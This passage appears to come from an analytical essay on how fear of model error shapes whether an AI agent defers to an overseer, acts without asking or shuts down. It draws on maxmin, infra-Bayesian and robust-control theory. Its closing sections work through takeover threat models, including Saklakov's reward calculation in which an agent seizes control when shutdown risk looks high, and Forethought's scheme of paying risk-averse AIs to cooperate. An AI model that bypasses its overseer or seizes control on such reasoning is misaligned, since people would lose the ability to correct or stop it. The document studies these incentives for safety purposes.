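The agent with the most doubt in the table changes its behaviour even more. When shutdown is worth −8, the worst-case values are −2 for acting, −5 for deferring and −8 for shutting down. The agent goes ahead with an action that may have only a 40 per cent chance of being good, because deferring and shutting down both look worse. A safe way to pause, such as finishing the current batch of records and then waiting, would remove most of this incentive to act.

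### Doubts that go together

The table lets the lowest p occur with the highest ε, but the agent may have reason to think they don't occur together. Suppose it can't tell which of two kinds of task it faces. If the task is technical, the agent is usually right and the overseer struggles to check its work. If the task is a matter of taste, the agent is less reliable and the overseer judges well.

| Model | p | ε | Act without asking | Defer |
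|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical task | 0.9 | 0.4 | 8 | 5 |
| Matter of taste | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Worst value | | | 4 | 5 |

The agent defers because deferring is worth at least 5, while acting might be worth only 4. If it ignored the link between p and ε and allowed any combination of their values, it would also have to consider a model with p = 0.7 and ε = 0.4. Deferring would then be worth only 3 in the worst case, so the agent would act, even though the possible values of p and ε are the same in both cases.

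Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of independence helps explain the difference. Two options count as independent only if, among other conditions, a single model is the worst for both. Here deferring does worst on the technical task, while acting does worst on the matter of taste. Recombining the numbers creates a single model that is worst for both.

Links between p and ε don't always favour deference. An unfamiliar situation may confuse both the agent and the overseer, so that one model has p at 0.9 and ε at 0.1 and the other has p at 0.7 and ε at 0.4. In the worst case, deferring is then worth 3 and acting is worth 4, so the agent acts. Designers who want deference would do better with an overseer who makes mistakes in different situations from the agent.

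Mixing whole models is harmless, unlike recombining their parts. Kosoy notes that adding every weighted average of the models to the set changes no worst value, because an average of two values is never below the lower one. Mixing options does make a difference, because, as Kosoy points out, a randomised choice can have a better worst case than any definite one. This never happens with a single model. In the technical-or-taste example, an agent that defers four times in five and acts without asking the rest of the time gets 5.6 on average under either model, compared with a worst value of 5 if it always defers. Caution would therefore lead an agent that is allowed to randomise to bypass the overseer a fifth of the time.

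### Learning agents that plan for the worst

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning based on the maxmin rule, and presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The theory is for agents in a world too complex for any of their models to be exactly right. In such a world, an agent that averages over its models can become certain of something false.

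A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are complete probability models, while an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of models, to which it can assign ordinary probabilities. Kosoy gave an example in episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. A hypothesis about an endless string of bits might say that every second bit is zero and leave the others unspecified. The agent can then learn the regular part without a theory of the rest. Kosoy explains that a Bayesian agent with no correct hypothesis about the irregular bits may fail to learn even the regular ones. Averaging over the set wouldn't help, because that turns it back into a single model. If the agent uses the maxmin rule and the truth is anywhere in the set, it is guaranteed at least the set's worst-case value.

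Such a guarantee would have helped the Bayesian agent that considered only two models, one in which 50 per cent of its proposals are good and one in which 90 per cent are. That agent stopped deferring, although the true rate was 75 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent has a single hypothesis, under which the chance of a good proposal is between 50 and 90 per cent and may change from one proposal to the next. This range includes the true rate. In the worst case, acting is worth 0 per proposal and deferring is worth 3.8, so the agent defers. At the true rate, it earns 6.3 per proposal.

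Another hundred good results wouldn't change this agent's choice, since its hypothesis still allows the next proposal to be as likely bad as good. This partly protects against Yudkowsky's problem of an agent that learns enough to stop deferring. But if the agent's only hypothesis about the overseer is that she may be wrong up to 60 per cent of the time, the same insensitivity to evidence means it will never defer, however often she turns out to be right.

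An agent with several candidate sets can learn which one fits. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) compare such an agent with one that knew the right set from the start and maximised its worst-case value. They prove that, in two standard kinds of problem, the learner's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If more than one set contains the truth, the learner does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. In the running example, with p as low as 0.7, suppose the agent considers two sets: one in which the overseer errs up to 40 per cent of the time, and one in which she errs up to 12 per cent. If the second contains the truth, the agent's average should approach at least 5.8, which in the worst case it can get only by deferring. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm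 would take too much computation to use as it stands.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans, cooks and moves things around. Fixed probabilities describe objects fairly well, but people are harder to predict and may react to how the robot has treated them, so the robot uses a set of models for people. This is a reasonable design, but if one of those people is the robot's overseer, its doubt about how the overseer will behave discourages it from deferring.

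An infra-Bayesian agent can also be cautious by refusing to bet. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a skilled predictor that chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. A bettor gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who thinks each answer equally likely takes the bet, but loses 47.5 cents a round on average because the predictor tends to pick questions the Bayesian will get wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every way the predictor might choose, finds that any bet loses money in the worst case, and declines. Declining here would correspond to shutting down in the off-switch game.

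Aryal, Azam and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It chose repeatedly between two levers, one of which gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the 70 per cent lever sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99 per cent sure it was in a safe world had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent, which assigned no probabilities to being in a safe or risky world, had a rate of 4 per cent.

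A Bayesian agent with the right odds did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. But when 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible result, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right odds. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only against a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. The lever experiment has no overseer, so it is evidence about the maxmin rule but not about deference.

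### Worst cases about what people want

On the forum where Kosoy and Appel posted their early work, readers have debated whether an infra-Bayesian agent could learn human values. One asked whether such an agent would assume the most pessimistic account of those values that the evidence allows. If it did, it might study people closely to rule out the worst possibilities, or it might see no point in studying them because it expects the worst whatever it learns. Another reader was concerned that the utilities that make a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to people, who would then find it hard to check and correct what the agent had learned.

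Planning for the worst case can remove Rob's reason to ask Alice before booking a hotel for her. Suppose he no longer trusts any odds and knows only that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her. The worst case for booking without asking is −40. If Alice never errs, the worst case for asking is 0, because she would refuse a bad booking. Shutting himself down is also worth 0, so Rob is indifferent between the two, although asking was worth 18 when he trusted the odds. If Alice might wrongly approve a bad booking 2 per cent of the time, the worst case for asking is −0.8, and Rob shuts himself down.

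This agrees with the condition that the highest ε be at most the lowest p. If p can be zero, any risk of a wrong approval makes deferring worse than shutting down. An agent that plans for the worst model therefore won't propose anything without some assurance that its proposals are often good.

A person may also have several utility functions at once. Benavoli and colleagues extend their version of the off-switch game to such a human, who may rule out an option only when another scores higher on every utility function. An agent could treat the utility functions as models and apply the maxmin rule to them. But if Alice cares about both price and comfort, both are part of what she wants rather than rival theories of which only one is true, and judging each hotel by its lower score would misrepresent her.

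### Is the answer built into the set?

These results may only reflect which models the designer put in the ambiguity set. A designer who wants deference can include models in which the agent performs poorly and the overseer performs well, and one who wants independence can do the reverse. Neth argues that a good prior may be as hard to write down as human preferences themselves, and the same seems true of ambiguity sets.

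The economics gives the sceptic some support. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's choices, so a wide set may reflect caution rather than ignorance. Nehring (2016) observes that ambiguity tends to disappear behind aversion to it in approaches based on tastes. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow the set to be read as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. A machine's designer has to decide which reading applies. The agent behaves the same way whether a lowest p of 0.7 is an estimate or a safety margin.

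Still, if shutdown is harmless, some patterns hold for every set in which p and ε vary separately. As under averaging, deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the overseer can't err, and never best if she might be wrong more than half the time. Between these extremes, widening the doubt about p can move the agent from acting to deferring and then to shutting down, but never back. Widening the doubt about the overseer never makes an agent start to defer.

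Evidence can also narrow the set. Suppose an overseer judges 200 test proposals and gets 24 wrong. A standard 95 per cent interval puts her error rate between about 8 and 17 per cent. With p as low as 0.7, the agent defers if she errs at most 30 per cent of the time, so a few points either way wouldn't change its decision. But the designers wrote the test proposals, and the overseer may do worse on cases they didn't think of. Someone has to decide how much higher to assume her error rate is on those cases.

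The set of models can also be too broad. If a disaster makes all three options worth −20 under one model, and no other model gives any option a value that low, then every option has the same worst value and the maxmin rule does not favor any of them. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by treating the disaster as a separate hypothesis with its own weight. The disaster then lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice.

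The edge of the set is harder to defend. If the lowest p is 0.7, an agent that allows for an error rate of 0.29 defers, but one that allows for 0.31 acts without asking. The agent can base its choice entirely on a model just inside the edge while ignoring one just outside it. Robust control avoids this cutoff by giving models less weight the further they are from a trusted one.

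## What does a robust-control agent do as its fear of error grows?

Robust control starts from one trusted model, called the reference model. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent turned this approach into a decision rule, the multiplier rule.

### An adversary who has to pay

Imagine an adversary who wants the agent to do badly. The agent picks an option f, and the adversary then replaces the reference model q with some other model p. The adversary pays for this change, and the payment goes to the agent. The value of the option is the lowest total the adversary can leave the agent with:

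V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ R(p‖q) }

The fear parameter λ sets the penalty for changing the model. When λ is large, the agent more or less trusts q, but it has more to fear as λ shrinks and the penalty falls.

R(p‖q), the relative entropy of p with respect to q, measures how far apart the two models are. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. If q gives an action a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and p gives it 45 per cent, R is 0.45 × log(0.45/0.10) + 0.55 × log(0.55/0.90), or about 0.41. Relative entropy also measures how fast evidence would distinguish the models. If p is true, each observation adds R, on average, to the log odds in favour of p, so ten observations would typically favour p by nearly 60 to 1.

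The agent doesn't have to search through every possible model to find the worst one. Let Z be the average of exp(−u/λ) under q. Let p* be the model that multiplies each probability in q by exp(−u/λ) and then divides by Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. For every outcome, the definition of p* gives

u + λ log(p/q) = λ log(p/p*) − λ log Z

Averaging both sides under p turns the left side into the adversary's total and the right side into λR(p‖p*) − λ log Z. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same, so the adversary does best by choosing p*. This leaves

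V(f) = −λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)]

The worst model shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The same formula describes an agent that trusts its model completely but dislikes risk, which will matter once the agent can take control.

### From acting to deferring to shutting down

The following figures are new calculations that apply the formula to the running example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.12 as the reference model. Deferring gains 10 with probability 0.792, loses 10 with probability 0.012, and otherwise yields nothing.

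| Fear parameter (λ) | Act without asking | Defer | Shut down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | 8 | 7.8 | 0 | Act |
| 100 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0 | Act |
| 20 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0 | Defer |
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0 | Defer |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 0 | Defer |
| 3 | −3.1 | 1.7 | 0 | Defer |
| 2 | −5.4 | −1.4 | 0 | Shut down |

The agent acts when λ is above 48.8, defers when it is between 2.4 and 48.8, and shuts down when it is below 2.4. Deferring beats acting when exp(10/λ) is greater than the ratio of wrong refusals to right ones, which is 0.108/0.088, or 1.23. This sets the upper threshold. Deferring beats shutting down when exp(10/λ) is less than the ratio of right approvals to wrong ones, which is 0.792/0.012, or 66. This sets the lower threshold.

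At λ = 10, the worst model for acting raises the chance of a bad action from 10 to 45 per cent. The expected payoff falls to 1.0, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 4.1 for the change. The worst model for deferring has to make both the agent and the overseer less reliable. It lowers p to 0.77 and raises ε to 0.27, which gives an expected payoff of 5.0 and a penalty of 1.6. Deferring is less affected because a bad action does harm only if the overseer also misses it.

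The agent fears very different errors at the two thresholds. At λ = 48.8, where it starts to defer, the worst model for acting puts the chance of a bad action at 14 per cent instead of 10. The agent could easily have missed this error, because a hundred observations would typically favour that model by only 2.5 to 1 if it were true. At λ = 2.4, the worst model for deferring has bad actions getting through 79 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent. If that model were true, a single observation would typically favour it by 26 to 1, so an agent with even a short track record on similar tasks could dismiss it. Moderate fear therefore leads to deference in this example, and only extreme fear leads to shutdown.

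Other reference models give different thresholds:

| p | ε | Acts when λ is above | Shuts down when λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | Never acts | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 48.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

If the overseer errs less than half the time and p is greater than ε, the agent defers over some range of λ. This range is narrow if the overseer is poor. A very confident agent defers only when its fear of error is large.

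In these figures, the adversary can distort both p and ε. If the agent instead fully trusts its estimate of the overseer's error rate and doubts only its own judgement, deferring is worth 7.2 at λ = 10, and the agent defers from λ = 73 down to about 0.5. If it trusts its own judgement and doubts only the overseer, acting is worth 8 at every λ and deferring is never worth more than 7.8, so no amount of fear makes it defer.

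The sequence also depends on shutdown being harmless. If shutdown is worth −8, then at λ = 10 deferring is worth 2.7 and acting is still worth 5.1, so the agent acts. It keeps acting until λ falls to 2.5, when it starts to defer. At that point, the action is 99.7 per cent likely to be bad under its worst-case model. Below about λ = 0.5, the agent shuts down despite the harm.

### Doubting every model at once

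An agent may have several models worth taking seriously, like the policy-maker with a handful of climate models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call these structured models, meaning that each has some scientific or practical rationale. They call all other probability distributions unstructured. Nobody would defend an unstructured model as a theory, but it may be closer to the truth than any of the structured ones. If Q is the set of structured models, their criterion is

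V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c is a measure of distance between models. The adversary may choose any model p, and pays according to how far p is from the nearest structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the structured ones. If c is λ times relative entropy, the agent can work out the multiplier value of an option under each structured model and take the lowest.

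As λ goes to infinity, the penalty on unstructured models becomes too large for the adversary to use them, and the criterion becomes the maxmin rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore call a maxmin agent neutral to misspecification. It is pessimistic about which of its models is right, but it doesn't worry that they are all wrong. They define neutrality as following the models whenever the models all agree, and prove that an agent in their framework is neutral exactly when it uses the maxmin rule.

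Suppose an agent has two models, one with p at 0.9 and the other with p at 0.95, and ε is 0.12 in both. Acting is worth 8 and deferring 7.8 under the first model, and 9 and 8.3 under the second. An agent that averages the models would act, and so would a maxmin agent. An agent that also fears misspecification, with λ = 10, defers, because it values acting at 5.1 and deferring at 6.5. If it thinks all its models are simplifications, it has a reason not to treat their agreement as settling the matter, though a critic might call its choice irrational because acting is worth more under both models.

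The extra fear can also reverse a choice that looked cautious. The maxmin agent that allowed p to be as low as 0.7 and ε as high as 0.4 acted without asking. If λ is also 10, acting is worth −0.7 and deferring is worth 0.6, so the agent defers. If λ falls below 8, it shuts down.

The agent's choice also depends on the size of the stakes. If every gain and loss in the running example is ten times larger, the thresholds for λ are also ten times larger, at 488 and 24. An agent with λ = 100 therefore acts without asking when 10 is at stake and defers when 100 is at stake, though p and ε are the same. An averaging or maxmin agent would make the same choice in both cases. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a related result about an agent that compares an uncertain option with a sure outcome. If mixing both with the same third outcome never changes the agent's preference, the agent must be neutral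 to misspecification. Fear of misspecification therefore seems to bring some sensitivity to stakes.

Relative entropy is infinite for any model that allows something the reference model rules out, so the adversary can't choose such a model. If an action is certain to be good under the reference model, the adversary can never make it bad, and the agent acts at every λ. If the overseer never errs under the reference model, the agent defers at every λ. Rob doesn't need to think of the former employer who owns the hotel, because the adversary can raise the chance that Alice will hate the hotel without giving a reason. But Rob must already think it possible that she would hate it that much.

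Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow other distances. With the Gini index, which is based on squared differences between probabilities, an option's value under moderate fear is its average payoff minus 1/(2λ) times the payoff's variance. In the running example, the agent would start to defer at a λ of about 41 instead of 49.

### Fear that depends on the evidence

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studies an agent whose fear of error rises and falls with experience. The agent has several structured models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It calculates each option's multiplier value under each model, then averages these values across the models. The main criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues uses the lowest value instead.

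This difference can decide whether an agent defers. Recall the agent that gave a weight of 0.8 to a model in which its action was certainly good and 0.2 to one in which it was a coin toss. Without fear, it behaves just like an agent with a single model and p = 0.9. With λ = 10, the two part ways:

| Agent | Act without asking | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, p = 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 | Defer |
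| Two models, average of multiplier values | 7.1 | 6.9 | Act |
| Two models, lowest multiplier value | −4.3 | 1.9 | Defer |

The averaging agent acts because the adversary can't distort the model in which success is certain. If p is 0.98 in one model and 0.58 in the other, which gives the same average, the agent defers again. In *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts*, Mudekereza (2026) uses the same averaging rule to study a firm that gives a researcher a set of models and a prior over them. The firm gains by spreading the prior out while keeping its mean the same, because this reduces the researcher's fear. Someone who wanted an agent to stay fearful would have a reason to narrow the prior around the same mean.

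In Lanzani's model, fear depends on how well the structured models have explained the past. The agent compares the best of them with the best of a much wider class of distributions, using the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the wider class fits the data. Lanzani's own parameter runs the other way from the λ used so far, so that a larger value means more fear. In terms of the λ above, the rule is

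1/λ = log-likelihood ratio / (c × number of observations)

where c is a constant that sets how strongly a poor fit affects the agent.

One of Lanzani's examples shows why this helps. An agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but the chance of heads is 90 per cent in one of the agent's models and 40 per cent in the other. The 40 per cent model fits better, so by Berk's result an agent that maximises expected utility ends up betting on tails, and loses an average of 0.2 per round. Under Lanzani's rule, the agent remains somewhat fearful because even the better model fits poorly. A short calculation shows that it stays out in the long run if c is below 0.2.

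Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, an agent using this rule does almost as well in the long run as the best payoff it could guarantee itself, and comes close to the best possible result when its models are nearly right. In some problems, no rule that is consistently more lenient or more demanding does both. Lanzani assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which may not be true for an agent that can learn about its overseer only by asking her.

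Lanzani's main theorem concerns an agent that settles on one action whose results its models don't describe correctly. There are three cases:

- A lenient agent puts too much of the poor fit down to chance. Its fear fades, and it ends up maximising expected utility under the models closest to the truth.
- A demanding agent reacts too strongly to the poor fit. It ends up following the maxmin rule over everything its models consider possible.
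- An agent that uses the rule above ends up as a robust-control agent, with λ set by how badly its best model still fits.

If the models do describe the results of the chosen action correctly, fear stops mattering and the agent maximises expected utility.

The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank choosing between a cautious and an aggressive monetary policy. Its models explain the results of the cautious policy well, so its fear falls and it switches to the aggressive one. The aggressive policy makes inflation more variable than the models predict, so the bank's fear rises and it switches back.

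An agent could alternate between deferring and acting in the same way. Suppose 90 per cent of the actions it proposes are good, but only 80 per cent of those it carries out without asking are, because nobody has removed the obstacles beforehand. Its model predicts 90 per cent in both cases, and ε is 0.12. If it always deferred, its model would fit perfectly, its fear would vanish and it would start to act. If it always acted, then with c = 1 its λ would settle at about 22.5, and it would start to defer. By Lanzani's second theorem, if the share of time it spends on each choice settles down, it acts without asking about 46 per cent of the time. Each time, it gets 6 on average instead of the 7.8 it would get by deferring.

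### Routine success and rare decisions

Lanzani's rule can make an agent less deferential just before it faces an unusual decision. When a model is right about routine work, the log-likelihood ratio stays about the same size on average as data accumulates. Dividing it by the number of observations makes 1/λ shrink, so λ grows roughly in proportion to that number.

An agent in the running example whose λ is 10 after 20 routine proposals stops deferring on routine work by about the 98th, when its λ passes 48.8. Higher stakes delay this change but don't prevent it. If the agent occasionally faced a decision with ten times as much at stake, it would at first shut down rather than take it on. After about 48 routine proposals it would defer on such a decision, and after about 980 it would act without asking.

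The agent may have learned very little about the rare decision from the routine proposals. An assistant that has moved hundreds of small files without trouble has not learned much about replacing a hospital's whole database. Its fear falls anyway, because a single number covers everything it does. A designer could have the agent keep a separate measure of fit for each kind of task, so that it starts each new kind of task with high fear. Someone would then have to decide which tasks are alike, and the agent's model may be wrong about that too.

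Success can also raise fear, if the agent's models didn't predict it. Mudekereza describes a laboratory working on LK-99, a material that some researchers claimed in 2023 was a room-temperature superconductor. A researcher gets an encouraging result and then finds that an impurity caused it. The models didn't predict this cause, so the researcher trusts them less. Mudekereza proves that an early success of this kind can raise the researcher's fear so much that no contract will persuade them to continue. In the long run, the researcher alternates between innovation and routine work, and the worse the models fit, the lower the limit on how often the researcher innovates.

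Lanzani's agent considers only the current round, but Mudekereza's agent plans ahead, so these effects don't depend on short-sightedness. They suggest that an AI agent should become more willing to defer after an unapproved action goes well for unexpected reasons, although an agent that simply counted successes would become less willing. Mudekereza advises firms to give coarse performance reports, so that a single surprising success reduces the researcher's trust in the models less. Designers who want an agent to keep deferring would instead want detailed reports that reveal when its model fits poorly.

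### When experience can't correct the agent

Formenti asks how fearful players end up behaving when they repeatedly face the same kind of situation but see only part of what happens. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given its beliefs, and nothing it sees contradicts those beliefs, even if they are false. Formenti extends this idea to players who fear that all their beliefs are wrong, using a general form of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' criterion. The thesis doesn't discuss human oversight, but its results are relevant to it.

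In one of Formenti's examples, a player can take a safe option worth 0.5 or rely on a partner, which pays 1 if the partner plays her part and 0 if she doesn't. The player knows from experience that the partner always plays her part. With mild fear, the player values relying on her at 0.75. With enough fear, the player values it at less than 0.5 and takes the safe option. More fear can therefore end a stable arrangement that works well for both sides. By analogy, a fearful agent might stop deferring to an overseer who has never let it down.

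This result depends on how the player measures the distance between models. Formenti's example uses squared differences, which allow the player to fear something that has never happened and that its reference model rules out. Under relative entropy, the adversary couldn't make a perfectly reliable partner fail. Formenti proves that, with distances of that kind, an ordinary equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice remains an equilibrium however much the players fear error. Whether an agent keeps deferring to a flawless overseer may therefore depend on a distance measure that its designers chose for mathematical convenience.

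Formenti also proves that the less the players see, the more patterns of behaviour can persist. Suppose an agent rightly puts p at 0.9 but believes that its overseer errs 40 per cent of the time, when in fact she errs 5 per cent of the time. With λ = 10, it acts without asking and gets 8 on average, though deferring would give it 8.5. Because it never asks, it doesn't learn how rarely she errs. More fear could change this, since at λ = 5 the agent values deferring at 1.2 and acting at 0.8, so it starts to ask and can learn how good she is. A report on her past decisions would give it the same information without making it more fearful.

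## Would a cautious agent take control to rule out the worst case?

An agent that can get past its overseer once may also be able to take control permanently. Fear of error might deter the agent from such a drastic step or push it to take one, since cautious people sometimes do less and sometimes leave less to chance. Central bankers have argued over a milder form of this question since the 1960s.

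### Does doubt call for weaker or stronger action?

Central banks change interest rates to steady the economy without knowing exactly how strong the effect will be. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. Economists concluded from his work that a policymaker should calculate the best response as if the model were right, then do somewhat less. The Banque de France illustrates this with a remark by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, that someone unsure of a medicine's strength should start with a smaller dose.

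A small example shows when the advice holds. A policymaker faces a problem of size a and intervenes with strength k. Each unit of intervention removes b units of the problem but has side effects. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

(a − bk)² + k²

The first term is the loss from what remains of the problem, and the second is the loss from side effects. The new calculations below compare a policymaker who averages over the two ends of each range, giving them even odds, with one who follows the maxmin rule.

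| What the policymaker doubts | Best k when averaging | Best k under the maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a = b = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its own effect (b from 0.5 to 1.5) | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| What happens if left alone (a from 0.5 to 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.6 |

Doubt about b, the effect of each unit of intervention, makes both policymakers intervene less. The averaging policymaker does so because a stronger intervention makes the result harder to predict. The maxmin policymaker plans for b = 0.5, where each unit achieves half as much with the same side effects. Doubt about a, the size of the problem, doesn't change what the averaging policymaker does, because only the mean of a matters to that choice. The maxmin policymaker prepares for a problem of size 1.5 and so intervenes 50% more than without that doubt.

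Doubt about b can also make a maxmin policymaker intervene more if the side effects are small. If they are a tenth as harmful, the best k without doubt is 0.91. When b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, averaging lowers the best k to 0.74, but the maxmin rule raises it to 1 because a weak intervention might leave most of the problem in place.

Larger models of the economy show the same split. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to a central bank that doesn't know how strongly spending reacts to interest rates or how fast firms adjust their prices. This bank should generally respond more strongly to inflation and output than a bank that knows both of these figures. Its worst case is usually an economy in which spending reacts strongly and prices adjust quickly, because outside shocks then do the most damage. With Giannoni's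 estimates, a bank that knows both figures offsets about 96 per cent of a typical shock, and the cautious bank offsets about 99 per cent in its worst case. In *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni found that a stronger response is also likely when the bank is unsure about the shocks.

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that the answer depends on what the bank fears. If the bank has no doubt about their model of the US economy, the best simple rule raises the interest rate by 2.71 points for each point of inflation and by 1.58 for each point by which output exceeds its sustainable level. If the bank guards against almost any error in the model or the shocks, these figures rise to 6.42 and 2.75. A family of rules between these two has an adjustable degree of fear, much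 like the λ of robust control.

The response is weaker when the bank fears a narrower set of errors. If it worries only about errors in the model, and those errors may change over time, the figures are 3.2 and 2.3 for the largest errors any rule can withstand. If the errors are fixed, the response to inflation is weaker than that of a bank with no doubts. Onatski and Stock attribute the strong responses to a particularly bad case, in which the economy is unstable when left alone and interest rates barely affect it. Only forceful action helps in that case, but it causes needless swings if the original model was nearly right.

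*Policymaking under uncertainty*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, makes the same point with simpler models. Robust control leads to gradual policy in a variant of Brainard's model and to aggressive policy in some others, so a worst-case rule alone doesn't determine whether a cautious policymaker does more or less.

### The case for taking control

This is only an analogy for AI oversight. A central bank can reverse its decision at the next meeting, and raising interest rates doesn't take away anyone's power to overrule the bank. But an AI agent could doubt both its own ability to run things well, which is like doubting b, and what people will do if they stay in charge, which is like doubting a.

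The case for taking control starts from the agent's doubt about what people will do. People change their minds, elect new leaders, fight wars and switch off machines. An agent that plans for the worst has to assume that they will do something terrible if it leaves them in charge. If taking control would remove that danger, a more cautious agent might want control more.

*The Veto Variable* makes a version of this argument that covers most goals. As long as people can cancel a goal, the agent can expect to achieve less of it, unless achieving the goal depends on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. The argument applies whatever the agent's attitude to risk, provided it prefers more of its goal to less. It also assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. An agent in the running example doesn't meet that condition, because it expects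 the overseer to catch some of its mistakes. And if every way of weakening the veto would lose the agent more than it gains, the agent has no reason to weaken it, even though the veto reduces what it can expect to achieve.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates an agent's incentive to take control. The agent earns one unit of reward per step and discounts each step's reward by 1 per cent relative to the one before. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that people shut it down, staying under their control is worth about 50 units. A takeover always succeeds in this model and is worth 99 units minus its cost. The agent therefore takes control if the cost is below about 49 units.

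Caution can make this worse. Suppose attempting a takeover has no direct penalty but only a 30 per cent chance of success, and the agent gets nothing if it fails. The attempt is then worth about 30 units, so an agent that trusts the 1 per cent estimate of shutdown risk per step stays where it is. But if that risk could be as high as 5 per cent, a maxmin agent values staying at only about 17 units, so it tries to take control.

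Such an agent may also bring about what it fears. Saklakov argues that no peaceful arrangement is stable if an agent loses nothing by confronting people and both sides know it, because people who understand the agent's incentives will try to shut it down first.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought proposes training AI systems to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power, and then paying them to cooperate. An agent with w dollars would have the utility function

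u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where α measures how much it dislikes risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent judges a gamble in the same way however rich it already is. Its utility never goes above 1, so beyond a certain point more money hardly matters to it. With α = 0.01, $394 already brings it about 98 per cent of the way there.

Suppose this agent has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and ends up with nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it sees a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it the $394 they have promised. It prefers to cooperate, because 0.51 × 0.9806 is slightly more than 0.5. An agent that valued money in proportion to the amount would cooperate only if promised more than half the universe. If the agent discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

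The smallest payment that works is (1/α) × log(P/(P − S)), where P is the chance that people pay and S is the chance that a takeover succeeds. If P is 90 per cent and S is 50 per cent, $81 is enough. If the prize for taking over is unlimited and P is no higher than S, no sum is large enough.

This agent is also extremely averse to catastrophes, which might seem like a reason to take control. Forethought considers an agent that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and that can use each dollar to make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. The agent would turn down a near-certain gain of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

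Suppose the earlier choice also carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear. A successful takeover would prevent it, so attempting one halves the risk to 10 per cent. If the agent cooperates, the risk stays at 20 per cent, but in about half of those cases the agent has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 per cent chance of a softened one.

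The agent still cooperates. With this utility function, 394 extra blue paperclips close about 98 per cent of the gap between an outcome's utility and the highest possible utility, however bad the outcome was. A 10.2 per cent chance of a softened catastrophe is therefore only as bad as a 0.2 per cent chance of a full one. Added to the 9.8 per cent, this is slightly less than the 10 per cent from attempting a takeover. Forethought concludes that such agents would prefer a good chance of softening a catastrophe to a slightly smaller chance of preventing it.

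The conclusion depends heavily on the exponential form of the utility function. If the harm instead grew with the square of the net number of red paperclips (red minus blue), the payment would remove only 36 per cent of it. Cooperating would then be as bad as a 16.4 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, and the agent would try to take control.

### Paying for unpredictability

Leaving humans in control may worry a cautious agent even if it foresees no specific catastrophe. For example, an agent that spends its wages on paperclips will slightly change where people are and what they do, and those changes may eventually affect paperclip production a century later. If the agent controlled the world, the number of paperclips would no longer depend on those changes.

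Forethought calculates how much extra pay would make up for this. In this version, a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, while every other outcome carries the same kind of random variation. Without the variation, the agent cooperates for enough money to make 392.95 paperclips. Adding variation of any size never raises that figure above 393.18.

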